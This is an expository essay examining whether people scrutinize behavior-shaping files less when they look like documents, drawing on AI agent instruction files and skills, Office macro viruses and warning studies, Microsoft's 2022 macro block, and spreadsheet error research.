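# Why people trust files that look like documents but act like code

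## What it means for a document to act like code

A behavior-shaping file is one whose content changes what a machine or an institution does. Program source code is the most obvious example, and programmers have built compilers, tests and review routines to check it. Many other behavior-shaping files look like paperwork. An invoice may contain a macro, a small program that runs inside the office software used to open it. A terms-of-service page binds the people who click past it. Many software projects now keep a page of written advice that AI systems load and follow when working on the project's code.

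Someone who opens one of these files sees a letter, a contract or some notes. This appearance plausibly makes people examine the file less closely before accepting it, but that explanation could be wrong, because people skip reading for many other reasons. Testing it requires carefully defining "looks like a document" and "acts like code".

### Look, effect and executor

A file's look is what a reader sees on opening it, such as prose, a table, a list of settings or a program. Its effect is what changes when somebody uses it, and its executor is the person or thing that brings about that effect. Executors differ in how consistently they act. A processor follows fixed rules, so the same program on the same input gives the same result. A language model can turn the same written instruction into different actions on different runs. The people who act on a contract for a court or a company have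 to interpret it, and they may disagree.

| File or dialog | What a reader sees | What it can do | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office file with a macro | A letter or invoice | Run a program on the reader's computer | Processor |
| Spreadsheet | A table of figures | Compute numbers that people act on | Processor |
| Terms of service | Legal prose | Bind the user and the company | Company or court |
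| Permission prompt | A short question with buttons | Let an app or an AI agent act | Operating system, browser or agent program |
| Update released as content | Data, settings or prompt text | Change how running software behaves | Processor or language model |
| Agent skill | A how-to guide | Extend what an AI agent does | Language model, plus a processor for any scripts |
| Agent instruction file | Project notes | Steer an agent's work across a project | Language model |

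A file's appearance is a poor guide to what will act on its contents. Claude Code, an AI programming tool from the company Anthropic, has a settings file made of keys and values, and the program checks many of those values before using them. However, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, it passes the value of the `language` key to the model without validation, as an instruction to respond in that language, so a misspelled name reaches the model as typed. Conversely, CLAUDE.md is a page of prose for the same tool, but writing `@README` in the middle of a sentence makes the program import the whole of that file, unless the writer puts the name in code marks, as Anthropic explains. A reader who takes the page for ordinary notes could easily miss this.

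### How a coding agent loads and follows instructions

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and writes files and runs commands to carry out a task. It consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the program starts a task by placing the user's request in a longer text, called the prompt, and sending it to the model, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The model outputs either text for the user or a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs a command. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* also describes this cycle, which repeats until the task is done.

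An instruction file is a text file that the program adds to the prompt. It is often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where ".md" stands for Markdown, plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, according to the format's own website, which calls it a "README for agents" after the README that introduces a project to human visitors. The format has no required fields, but a typical file covers how to install the project, which style to write in and how to run the tests. If the file lists test commands, the agent will try to run them.

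Codex and Claude Code load instruction files automatically, so no one has to open the files for them to take effect. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that before Codex starts work, it reads a personal file from the user's home folder. It then goes from the project's top folder down to the one where the user is working, takes at most one file from each, and joins the texts in that order. Where they conflict, later text overrides earlier text. By default, Codex stops adding files once the total reaches 32 KiB, which still allows a lot of text. Claude Code joins files in a similar way, but it doesn't load files in subfolders until the model works on something there, so new instructions can enter the prompt partway through a task.

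Once the text is in the prompt, it can influence the model's behavior but not guarantee it. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't promise strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or conflicting. If two files contradict each other, the model may follow either. For anything that must hold every time, Anthropic points users to settings, which the program enforces, and hooks, which are commands the program runs at fixed points regardless of what the model generates.

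A skill is an installable folder that extends an agent. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires one file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and allows scripts and reference material beside it. At startup, the agent loads the name and a short description of every installed skill into its prompt. It loads a skill's full instructions only when it activates the skill for a task, and the other files only when the task requires them. Someone who reads just the description before installing has read the part that governs when the skill runs, but very little of what it does. The format's validator checks the header and the naming rules, but the body has no format restrictions. Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) stress in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* that installing a skill is a lasting decision, because it stays in effect until the user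 removes it, unlike a prompt, which covers one request.

Teams often change these files through a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before it is merged into a project. This is convenient for research because the same reviewers handle code changes in the same interface.

### One rule in three forms

Suppose an online shop wants to delete logs, its software's records of events, after 30 days. An administrator could write this rule as a shell command, a line of text that the operating system runs. They could also put it in the configuration of logrotate, a Linux tool that manages logs, or write it as a sentence in AGENTS.md.

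```
Shell command:
find /var/log/shop -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete

Configuration setting:
/var/log/shop/*.log {
    daily
    rotate -1
    maxage 30
}

Instruction file:
Delete logs older than 30 days.
```

For each version, it helps to ask what triggers it, to what degree it determines the outcome, and which oracle could catch a mistake. An oracle is an independent check, such as a test or compiler, that shows whether a change is correct.

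The shell command runs when someone enters it or when a scheduler starts it. It completely determines the outcome, which differs slightly from the English. GNU, the free-software project behind this version of `find`, documents that the program counts a file's age in whole 24-hour periods and rounds down. A log last changed 30 days and 20 hours ago therefore counts as 30 days old, and because `+30` means more than 30, the log isn't deleted until day 31. Word order matters far more. GNU warns that putting `-delete` first makes `find` try to delete everything below the starting folder, regardless of age. Replacing `-delete` with `-print` is a good way to check the command, because the program then lists the files it would have removed.

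A logrotate configuration file takes effect without anyone starting it by hand, since logrotate normally runs as a daily job. Its rules are fixed, but some are surprising. According to the manual page *logrotate(8)*, the tool checks the age limit only when a log is due for rotation, which means setting the current log aside as an old version. If the limit is 30 days and `daily` is changed to `monthly`, a log that is 29 days old at one check stays for another month. The line `rotate -1` looks unnecessary, but without it the default is `rotate 0`, which removes old versions immediately (unless a global option sets another number). Someone who wrote only `daily` and `maxage 30` could therefore lose a month of logs that the file appears to keep. Users can check what a file would do by running logrotate in debug mode, which prints messages without changing anything.

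Claude Code has a similar setting for the records of its own sessions. The key `cleanupPeriodDays` sets how many days the program keeps these records before deleting them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the default is 30, the minimum is 1, and a value of 0 fails with a validation error. If the program cannot read the settings file, it pauses the deletion and shows a warning. But a user who types 3 instead of 30 gets no error, because 3 is a valid value. A default can also affect people who never wrote or read a setting. In October 2025, the software developer Simon Willison complained of the "nasty default behavior" that deletes these records after 30 days, and recommended a value of 99999, which postpones the deletion by 274 years (Willison, 2025).

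The sentence in AGENTS.md doesn't run on a schedule. The agent loads it at the start of each session, and it takes effect only if the model treats it as relevant to the task. If nobody starts a session for two months, the logs pile up. If someone asks the agent why the disk is full, the model may well act on the sentence, probably by writing a shell command much like the one above. The English rule then ends up as code anyway, but the model writes that code during the session, after any review of the file is over.

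The sentence also doesn't specify which files are logs, or whether their age is counted from the last change or from the date in the file name. The model fills in these details itself, and may do so differently from one run to the next. Wen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a skill has a harmless script that lists files nobody has updated for a year, and instructions that tell the agent to remove whatever looks unused. On some runs, the agent may delete files the user still needs.

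There is no equivalent of `-print` for the sentence "Delete logs older than 30 days" on its own. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) describes a skill as "inert text until a model reads it", and the same applies to this sentence, so a test always exercises the model and the text together on some task. The administrator could put files of known ages in a copy of the folder, run the agent twenty times and count the runs that removed the right ones. The resulting pass rate would be useful, but it would cover only one model on one task and fall well short of what a compiler provides. Claude Code can also have the model check instruction files for contradictions and for references to files or commands that do not exist, but this audit would find nothing wrong with the sentence.

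Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, argue that because instruction files lack such an oracle, human review is their only quality gate. They cite an AGENTS.md rule that directed the agent to build with a version of the Go language that did not exist when the rule was written. The argument is mostly right, but code has the same problem to a lesser degree. If the law requires the shop to keep its logs for 90 days, all three versions are wrong, and neither a test run of `find` nor logrotate's debug mode will reveal it. The two technical versions do let someone see the exact consequences in advance.

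### The claim and the ways to test it

The claim is that people examine a behavior-shaping file less closely when it looks like a document than when it looks like a program. A clean test would vary only the file's look and keep its effect and executor the same. Researchers could show one group an agent's instructions as a formatted page and another group the same instructions formatted to resemble source code, with the same mistakes in both. If both groups missed equally many mistakes, that would be evidence against the claim. The three log rules would not make a clean test because they also differ in difficulty and executor.

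A low level of scrutiny proves little on its own. Earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite found no comments on 64.7% of pull requests, so neglect is common even outside instruction files. The relevant measure is the difference in scrutiny between document-like files and comparable files that look like code.

Researchers measure scrutiny in several ways, all of them imperfect. Reading time is easy to record but does not distinguish careful readers from slow ones. Comments are easy to count across thousands of pull requests, but many contain no judgment. Yang and colleagues therefore look for substantive review, which raises at least one real concern about the content of a change. Saying "looks good to me" or summarizing the changed files does not qualify. Their coders, who did not know whether a comment came from a person or an AI, agreed closely on what counted as substantive (Cohen's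 kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.918). This measure still misses reviewers who read every line, find no problem and write nothing.

Rejections show how often people refuse something or send it back, but they are informative only if some of the items deserved it. To make sure some do, a researcher can plant mistakes or dangerous items and report the detection rate, the share of them that people notice. This is the most direct of the four measures, provided the researcher also counts false alarms, since a person who flags everything will detect every planted fault. However, people who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than they would at work.

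Even if people really do treat documents and programs differently, the cause could be something other than appearance. Reading may take more time than it seems worth. Habit may play a part, including habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal that is repeated without consequence. People may trust the source and see no need to check the text. The dangerous part may be hidden, so even a careful reader would miss it. A default may also take effect unless someone steps in, in which case acceptance is little evidence that anyone looked.

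## Office macros: programs inside letters and invoices

Virus writers have hidden programs called macros in Word and Excel files since the mid-1990s, and Microsoft has repeatedly changed how easily they can run. Researchers have also watched people decide whether to run a macro during ordinary email work. Macros therefore provide evidence about how closely people check files and what happens when security no longer depends on their checking.

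### How a letter can carry a program

A macro saves office workers from repeating the same steps, for instance by filling a customer's details into a standard letter. It is a form of active content, meaning program code carried inside a document. Word shows the letter and hides the code. *In the Beginning was the Word* (Krukov, 1996) compared the inside of a Word file to an entire filing system, with its own directories and blocks of data. One stream of data held the text, the macros, the menus and anything else added during editing. A pointer at a fixed place in the stream led to a table that gave the position of each macro. Virus scanners had to follow the pointer and read the table to find out whether a file contained macros.

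An author could also keep others from inspecting the code by marking a Word macro "Execute Only" or setting an Excel macro sheet's visibility to `xlVeryHidden`. A recipient could then read the whole letter but not the program inside it, even if they looked for it.

The danger comes from macros that start by themselves. Word ran a macro named AutoOpen whenever someone opened the file that contained it. A macro named after a built-in command, such as FileSave, ran in place of that command, so a click on Save could start it. Only Word templates could contain macros, according to *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), a bulletin from CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer incident team. But anyone could disguise a template as a document by changing its extension from .DOT to .DOC.

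The Concept virus, which appeared in 1995, combined these features. When someone opened an infected file, its AutoOpen macro copied the virus into normal.dot, a template whose macros are available in every open document. There it installed a macro named FileSaveAs, which added the virus to files as the person saved them. Concept did little other than spread and display a box containing the digit 1 on its first run. Its macro named Payload did nothing. In September 1995, the Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that Microsoft had unwittingly spread the virus on a CD-ROM it sent to hardware makers.

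Five months later, CIAC rated the vulnerability to macro viruses as high, because "most users are not in the habit of scanning documents". It told them to scan Word files as they already scanned programs. This fits the claim that people check documents less carefully than programs, although CIAC asserted the habit in its bulletin without measuring it. Not scanning documents had been sensible before Concept because, as The Christian Science Monitor explained, viruses could then spread only by attaching themselves to files that contained programs.

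Melissa, a Word macro virus released in March 1999, spread by email. When someone with Microsoft Outlook opened an infected document, the macro sent copies to the first 50 entries in their address book. The subject line included the sender's name, and the message began "Here is that document you asked for". Whatever the file looked like, recipients had good reason to open it because a colleague seemed to have sent it at their request.

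Estimates of the virus's damage differ widely. HSToday's *An $80 Million Cyber Crime in 1999 Foreshadowed Modern Threats* gives the FBI's figure of $80 million for cleanup and repair. *Microsoft Office Macro Warnings* (Gutfleisch, Peiffer and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of nearly half a billion dollars. The lower figure is probably safer to use, since it covers a definite kind of cost and the virus's creator acknowledged more than that amount of damage when he pleaded guilty.

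### The Lotus Notes field study

In *Did You Ever Have To Make Up Your Mind* (2002), Zurko, Kaufman and colleagues at IBM studied how people handled active content in Lotus Notes, an email and office program. They examined how well each person's copy of Notes guarded against unsigned active content in an organization of 500 people. A digital signature identifies who vouches for a piece of code, so the program cannot identify the source of unsigned code. Most people had settings that did not allow such code to run from an email.

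However, Notes could also let users override those settings. When asked to decide in the middle of their work, many users whose settings would have blocked the code were willing to let it run. Zurko and colleagues observe that users often don't understand the effects of a security decision well enough to make an informed choice.

People may also have trusted the sender. A signature on a message is evidence of who sent it, which is usually what an office recipient wants to know. But it gives no assurance about a program inside the message, which may have come from someone else.

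Being offered a choice may also have reassured them. They could have inferred that someone had already judged the code safe, because otherwise the company's administrators or the makers of Notes would have blocked it. That inference is usually reasonable, since employers do not usually offer staff dangerous options. Here it would have been a mistake, because the default was to refuse and the question went to someone who probably knew little about the code.

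If people do reason this way, an alert can make them more trusting than no alert would. The same reasoning would apply to an alert about an ordinary program, so it competes with the idea that the document's appearance is to blame. The field study cannot show which explanation is right, because it looked at active content in Notes and did not compare it with the same code sent as an obvious program file.

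### The Bochum experiment

Gutfleisch and colleagues, at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, studied the macro warnings in Microsoft Office 2019. They recruited 36 people to test the speed of a new Outlook plugin, which did not actually exist. Each participant played the assistant to a manager at a chemical company and worked through 14 emails on a remote computer. In the briefing, participants learned that the company had recently suffered a security breach and had invested in a large awareness campaign. They also received its IT guidelines five days before the study.

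Eight of the emails had attachments with macros. Four came from the supposed boss and contained real tasks, such as filling in a missing address in an Excel sheet. The other four were phishing emails, including one with an invoice that appeared to come from a well-known telecommunications provider. No task required a macro, but 23 of the 36 participants (63.9%) enabled at least one. They did so 54 times in the boss's files and 39 times in the phishing attachments, or 93 times overall.

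Many participants recognized the phishing emails and left the attachments alone. For those who opened them, the warning seems to have helped very little. In the phishing files, the study recorded 39 macro activations, one case of someone ignoring the warning, and none of someone closing it. In the boss's files, people often ignored the warning and kept working, probably because the tables were usable without macros. At least one phishing document instructed the reader to enable macros, supposedly to repair it.

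Nearly all the participants noticed the warnings. Afterward, 31 said they had seen both messages that Office displays, and 28 said they understood what the warning meant. But in interviews, 26 said they had seen no risk or had not understood what the message was about, and 22 said they did not know what macros were. One man believed he couldn't type in the document without macros. Thirteen participants thought they had to click both buttons to see the full content, although it was already on the screen. Some could not reject the false statement that macros help users recognize viruses.

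One participant's account in particular suggests that closer reading would not solve the problem. She first suspected that somebody might be trying to get into her computer. She then read the message through, concluded that she could not continue with the attachment unless she clicked, and clicked. By most measures she had scrutinized the message, but she lacked the knowledge to make use of what she read.

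Better knowledge did not clearly protect people either. Gutfleisch and colleagues found that what participants did with macros did not correlate significantly with their self-rated IT skills, their answers to the questions about macros, or the accuracy of their explanations. But the study had only 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

#### How one button trained the next click

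Office first opened a file from the internet in Protected View, a restricted mode that prevents editing, and showed a yellow bar with an "Enable Editing" button. A participant who needed to fill in an address had to click it. A second yellow bar then appeared with an "Enable Content" button, which switched on the macros. The two bars looked almost identical, even though the first click was necessary and the second was a mistake.

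Several participants complained about this. One asked what the difference was between enabling editing and enabling content. Another argued that a real warning should be red, particularly when it follows a harmless request in the same yellow. Eleven people admitted they had clicked instinctively or out of habit. The researchers call this a "click habit" and trace it to two decades of dialogs that users had to accept to continue. It overlaps with habituation but goes further, because Office had trained people to click as well as to stop noticing warnings.

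The word "content" on the button probably made things worse. Participants wanted to work with the document's content, and the button seemed to offer it. Nobody clicked the warning text for more information.

#### What the reasons suggest about appearance

Besides habit, participants gave two main reasons for enabling macros. About a quarter said they had no choice if they wanted to continue. Seven had already decided that the email was trustworthy, one of them because he assumed the IT department filtered out anything malicious. Of those who did not enable macros, eight said they had seen no need, two did not know what the warning was about, and only three mentioned a security risk.

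No reported answer said that an invoice or a table looked too harmless to contain a program. People may be unable to name such an influence, so this is weak evidence against the claim. The answers are better evidence that other causes were at work. When participants talked about appearance, they described the warning's mild color, small size and resemblance to the bar before it.

The sample was narrow. The researchers recruited participants through friends and relatives, nobody was older than 38, and most had a university degree. Participants also used somebody else's computer, which may have made them less cautious, although 33 of the 36 agreed that the tasks were like those in a real company. As in the Lotus Notes study, no group received the same program without a document around it.

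### From one button to no button

The warning that the Bochum team tested came from a long series of changes, which Gutfleisch and colleagues trace back to Office 2000. That version could run signed macros from trusted sources and disable unsigned ones automatically. Most users could then run an unsigned macro only by changing their security settings. Office 2007 kept macros off by default but added a notice with a button to switch them on. The researchers regard this as a step backward, and their experimental results support that view.

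| Year | Default for an unsigned macro in a file from the internet | How a user could run it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Disabled | Change the security settings |
| 2007 | Disabled, with a notice | Click a button in the notice |
| 2022 | Blocked, with a notice | Remove the file's internet mark, or use another trusted route |

In all three rows, the macro is off until someone acts. The practical difference is how much the person has to do, and whether Office offers the action just when they want to get on with their work.

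Microsoft observed that macro-based malware seemed to keep its appeal because victims were likely to enable macros. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) counted 1,370 malicious documents, of which only 158 were linked to a publicly known software flaw. In one of the organizations studied, 313 of 615 malicious documents concerned financial matters. Purchase orders and résumés were also common. The attackers evidently thought that ordinary paperwork made a good disguise. Companies also receive many genuine invoices, so the disguise may have worked because recipients expected such files, not because the files looked unlike programs.

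In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove the button that enabled macros in files from the internet. It explained that a notification bar had warned users about macros, but they could still enable them with a click, and many did so "unknowingly". In TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*, Dustin Childs, communications manager of the Zero Day Initiative at the security company Trend Micro, said history has shown that users will click on any warning. That is too strong, since 13 of the 36 people in Bochum enabled nothing, but an attacker who sends thousands of emails doesn't need every recipient to enable macros.

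#### How the block works

The new rule depends on where a file came from. Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to files that arrive from the internet, such as downloads and email attachments. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes what Office checks when someone opens a marked file with macros. Office runs the macros if the file is in a Trusted Location, or if they carry a signature from a publisher already trusted on that computer. Otherwise it applies any policy the organization has set. If there is no policy, it runs the macros only if the user had enabled them in that file before the change. In every other case it blocks them and displays a banner headed "Security Risk", which has a button to learn more but no button to enable the content.

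A determined user can still remove the label by opening the file's Properties dialog and ticking a box marked "Unblock". This takes only a few clicks, and an attacker could write instructions for it. But the dialog is outside the document, few people have any reason to open it, and no earlier click leads naturally to it.

Microsoft began rolling out the block to users of a preview version on April 12, 2022, but withdrew it in July, citing user feedback. Ducklin explains in *Office macro security* that many organizations kept shared files on cloud servers and treated them as internal, while Office treated them as files from the internet. On July 20 Microsoft announced that it was resuming the rollout with clearer documentation, and the block began reaching the main release channel on July 27. Companies on the slowest update schedule got it in January 2023. The block applies only to Office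 on Windows.

### What attackers did next

Attackers began to abandon macros before the block reached most users. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that their use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. According to Computer Weekly, there were just under 70 campaigns in the first month and just over 21 in the last. The period ended a month before the block reached the main release channel, so blocked macros cannot account for most of the fall. Microsoft had announced in October 2021 that it would disable an older type of Excel macro, which explains some of it. The rest was apparently due to attackers preparing for the block after reading about it.

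A few large groups can strongly affect the count. Proofpoint notes that the group behind the Emotet malware probably caused a jump in the older Excel macros in March 2022. Other observers still saw the same general shift. NCSC Ireland (2022), the country's cybersecurity center, reported in June that the changes to macros had forced criminals to turn to other file types. In *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, Wixey describes fewer detections of common Office formats at the security company Sophos, as well as attacks that used archives and disk images instead.

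Disk images and archives, which are files that contain other files, appealed to attackers partly because they got around the block. When someone downloaded one, Windows marked the container as coming from the internet but did not mark the document inside, so the user could again turn on the extracted document's macros with one click. Attackers could also skip macros and put a program or a Windows shortcut in the container. According to Proofpoint, the number of campaigns using containers and shortcuts rose by nearly 175% over the same nine months.

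Attackers with money at stake moved quickly to disk images, which look nothing like letters. They probably wouldn't have done so if attacks worked only because the file resembled paperwork. The move didn't last, though. IBM's security team found that by 2023 one common type of disk image had fallen to 3% of the containers and archives it saw in malicious email, probably because mail filters had adapted. Attackers shifted toward links, placed either in the email itself or in PDF attachments. IBM comments that an email with a PDF looks far less suspicious than one with a disk image, which fits the idea that appearance matters. It also points out that companies can't just block PDFs, because legitimate mail depends on them, and this would attract attackers even if no recipient cared what the file looked like.

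Spam carrying documents with malicious macros fell by 93% from 2022 to 2023 in the email that IBM monitored, with almost none after late March. Some attackers kept using Office documents, but instead of macros they exploited a flaw in Office's equation editor that Microsoft had fixed in 2017 but some organizations had never patched. Those files work without anyone clicking "Enable Content".

IBM's count ends with 2023, so it doesn't show how common macro attacks are in 2025 or 2026. Microsoft extended the block to its Project software in August 2024, and its documentation still describes the "Security Risk" banner as having no enable button.

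### Whether blocking succeeded where warnings failed

Blocking macros in emailed files very probably curbed their use in attacks, which warnings had failed to do. For fifteen years, Office had displayed a warning and let the recipient decide, and macros remained a standard way into companies. Within about a year of Microsoft announcing the change, attackers had largely stopped using them. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* attributes the wider upheaval in criminal methods largely to Microsoft's decision. The attackers' behavior is good evidence that blocking worked, because they quickly learn which methods bring in victims and have every reason to keep using one that does.

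It is less clear how much safer people became. These figures count campaigns and emails, not infected computers, and some attackers switched to other file types. Detection was also improving at the same time. In addition, the figures compare the block with a rather bad warning. Gutfleisch and colleagues cite an experiment on phishing websites in which 79% of participants heeded a warning that interrupted them, compared with 13% for one that only appeared on the page. A macro warning that interrupted people in a similar way might have prevented many of the clicks seen in Bochum.

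The block stopped attacks by preventing recipients from enabling a macro on the spot, without making them read more carefully. They may give the invoice as little attention as before, so the fall in macro attacks provides almost no evidence about whether the look of a document lowers scrutiny.

Blocking macros also moved work onto other people. Under Microsoft's announcement, one commenter whose business makes Excel reports complained that clients contacted them about blocked macros every day. Another firm, which sells a financial model as a spreadsheet with macros, had bought a certificate to sign its code so that clients' IT departments would be less reluctant to trust the file.

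## Spreadsheets: formulas that look like tables

A spreadsheet's ordinary formulas make it a program, even without macros. They run without a warning because running them is what the file is for. Researchers have counted the errors in working spreadsheets, planted errors for people to find and, in one experiment, varied the formatting to see whether people trusted the figures more.

### A program in a grid

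A spreadsheet cell holds either a typed value or a formula that calculates a value from other cells. According to *The spreadsheet interface*, beginners have to master only two concepts: cells as variables, and functions as relations between them. When someone changes a value, the software recalculates every formula that depends on it, directly or through other formulas. The screen normally shows only the results. To see a formula, a reader has to click on its cell or switch the display to formulas.

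Suppose a health service wants the average wait at its five clinics to be no more than 25 minutes. An employee enters the waiting times and two formulas:

| Row | Column A | Column B as shown | Column B as stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | South | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | East | 19 | 19 |
| 4 | West | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | Harbor | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | Average wait | 22.5 | `=AVERAGE(B1:B4)` |
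| 7 | Target of 25 minutes | Met | `=IF(B6<=25,"Met","Missed")` |

The range in row 6 stops one row too early, so the average leaves out Harbor. The correct average is 27 minutes, and the service has missed its target. The formula in row 7 is correct, but it uses the wrong average from row 6.

The wrong average is easy to accept because 22.5 is close to most of the numbers above it. Someone could check all five waiting times against the clinics' records and find nothing wrong. To find the error, they would have to recalculate the average or look at the formula. Excel can flag a formula that leaves out neighboring numbers, which makes it a partial oracle, but only for people who then check the formula.

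Mistakes like this often arise when a table grows. Tukiainen (2000) notes that a formula refers to locations on the sheet, so users have to remember to change the references when the data area changes size. If Harbor opened after the employee wrote the formula, it may have been correct at the time. In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008), two early lists of common mistakes both include incorrect ranges.

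Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Calculation View*, attribute a large class of spreadsheet errors to people's inability to see the underlying computation clearly. This differs from the claim that tables make people less careful, because even a careful reader could miss the Harbor mistake when the formula is out of sight.

### How common errors are

Raymond Panko, a business professor at the University of Hawaii, has collected audits of spreadsheets that organizations used. His *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that auditors found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but that the most recent audits, which generally used better methods, found errors in at least 86%. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) gives a figure of 94%, which many later authors repeat. Panko also calculated that, on average, 5.2% of cells contained an error.

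Powell and colleagues show that the 5.2% is unreliable. It covers only 43 spreadsheets, 30 of them from one firm that reviewed financial models. The firm's auditors had raised "issues" about 6.9% of the unique formulas, but an issue isn't necessarily an error. They were also reviewing first versions, which the developers then revised six times on average. Without those 30 models, the same calculation gives about 1.3%. The 94% has similar weaknesses, since most of the audits behind it gave little or no information about what counted as an error. Powell and colleagues still think errors are common, and they found no study of actual spreadsheets in which errors were rare.

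Many errors do little harm. Auditors of three large workbooks found 1,832 faulty cells but classed only 241 as having quantitative errors, which produce wrong numbers. The rest contained risky practices, such as typing a number into a formula where a cell reference belongs. Two professional auditors independently gave Panko data suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets have a "show stopper" error. That is much less alarming than 94%, but it is an estimate from interviews.

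Even a low cell error rate can make a large spreadsheet unreliable. If each formula has a probability *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability of at least one error among *N* formulas is

E = 1 − (1 − e)^N

If 1% of formulas contain an error, a sheet with 20 formulas has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a sheet with 200 has an 87% chance. Not every error affects the final result, but a longer calculation is more likely to contain one that does.

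People seem to underestimate how likely they are to make errors in spreadsheets. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008), business students built a two-year income statement from a written description. The 35 who worked alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. Students in groups of three made errors in 27% of their spreadsheets. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked which of those who had worked alone thought they were among the few who got it right, well over half raised their hands.

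In a second experiment, Panko told some students what percentage of earlier students had made errors on the same tasks. In that group, 25% built two correct spreadsheets, compared with 7% of the others. The groups had only 28 and 27 members, so the difference is about five people. But it suggests that telling people about past errors can make them more careful, even when the spreadsheet looks the same.

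### Worse than programs, or checked less?

Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) puts the error rate at 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in ordinary programs and 3.9% of cells in spreadsheets. The comparison is rough, because a cell and a line of code don't take the same amount of work to write, and the spreadsheet figure depends heavily on which studies are included. Still, the rates are close enough that people are probably not far more careless with formulas than with code.

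The larger difference between software and spreadsheets is in testing after development. According to Panko, software projects usually devote about a third of their effort to finding and correcting errors at that stage. Organizations rarely require spreadsheets to be tested, and few people who build them test them systematically on their own initiative.

The claim about appearance would predict this, but there are other good explanations. Many people who build spreadsheets have never learned to test software, and they may also get little feedback. A programmer who tests a program sees how many mistakes it had, while someone who skips testing finishes early and usually doesn't hear about any mistakes. Panko argues that this rewards people for not checking and keeps them overconfident.

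Managers don't seem to regard spreadsheets as harmless. Powell and colleagues report that when Caulkins and colleagues asked 44 people whether spreadsheet errors were a significant threat to decisions, 25 agreed. Yet in interviews, Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) found that checking was mostly informal, and some managers relied on people to spot gross errors. If people recognize the danger and still don't test, a reassuring appearance can't be the whole explanation. Lack of time or of a routine is at least as plausible.

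An informal check can catch a wildly wrong result, but it would probably miss an average of 22.5 minutes where the answer should be 27.

### What people find when they look

People miss many errors even when they are looking for them. Powell and colleagues review several experiments in which researchers planted errors in a spreadsheet and asked people to find them. In one by Galletta and colleagues, participants found about 55%, and expertise in both accounting and spreadsheets helped. Howe and Simkin reported that participants found 67%. Panko and Halverson compared individuals with groups. According to Powell and colleagues, the individuals found only a third of the errors, while the groups found about two-thirds.

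A second experiment by Galletta and colleagues bears more directly on appearance. Participants looked for errors on paper or on a screen, and saw either the formulas or only their results. Overall, they found about half the errors, and those who saw the formulas found no more than those who didn't. People working on paper found more errors than people working on a screen, but took longer. Another group received a printout with each formula in small type directly under its result, which did not help either.

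If a sheet of bare numbers makes people careless, showing the formulas should have improved the detection rate, but it didn't. This result also counts against the view that errors survive mainly because formulas are hidden.

However, everyone in the experiment was told to look for errors. At work, the look of a table might affect whether people check at all, which the experiment couldn't measure. A grid also still looks like a table when its formulas are visible. And visible formulas may have had two effects that canceled out, exposing some mistakes while giving people more to read.

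A spreadsheet user can have access to a formula without reading it. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), Bishop and McDaid asked people to correct the errors in a small spreadsheet. Those who inspected a larger share of the critical cells found and corrected more errors. Professionals' correction rate for formula errors was also 16% to 25% higher than students'. Skill could therefore explain some of the link between inspection and success, since people who understand spreadsheets may know which cells to open.

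Organizations also cannot count on people finding errors as they use a spreadsheet. Teo and Tan had 70 people build a spreadsheet and then change some of its assumptions to see what would happen. Only 13 corrected any of their errors while making these changes, and participants introduced many new ones.

### Does good formatting make people more confident?

In 1996 Reithel, Nichols and Robinson published an experiment on how size and formatting affect a spreadsheet's perceived reliability. Participants looked at a short and a long spreadsheet with poor formatting and a short and a long one with good formatting, then rated their confidence that each was correct. According to Panko, they expressed "substantially more confidence" in the long, well-formatted spreadsheet than in any of the others.

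The formula for accumulating errors implies that, other things being equal, a longer spreadsheet is more likely to contain a mistake, so participants were most confident where they had more reason to worry. Panko's summary doesn't include the number of participants or the size of the difference in confidence, so the direction of the result is more useful than the word "substantially".

In Panko's account, only the long, well-formatted spreadsheet stood out. The short one was also well formatted, so the pattern doesn't support a simple rule that good formatting produces trust. Panko suggests that participants saw a spreadsheet too large to test easily, took its formatting as a sign that it was in good order, and stopped judging it any further. On this view, formatting matters most when checking is hard, because it gives people an excuse not to check.

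A more charitable explanation is that participants treated good presentation as evidence of care. Someone who lays out a long workbook carefully may well have been careful with its formulas too. Powell and colleagues describe a study by Kruck that gives this some support. An expert rated spreadsheets for ease of use and for how well they separated inputs from outputs. The best-rated spreadsheets averaged 4 errors, and the worst-rated averaged 24. Good organization and attractive formatting are different things, but they probably often go together. Participants may have relied on a rule that works fairly well in an office but fails in an experiment, where the researcher chooses the formatting.

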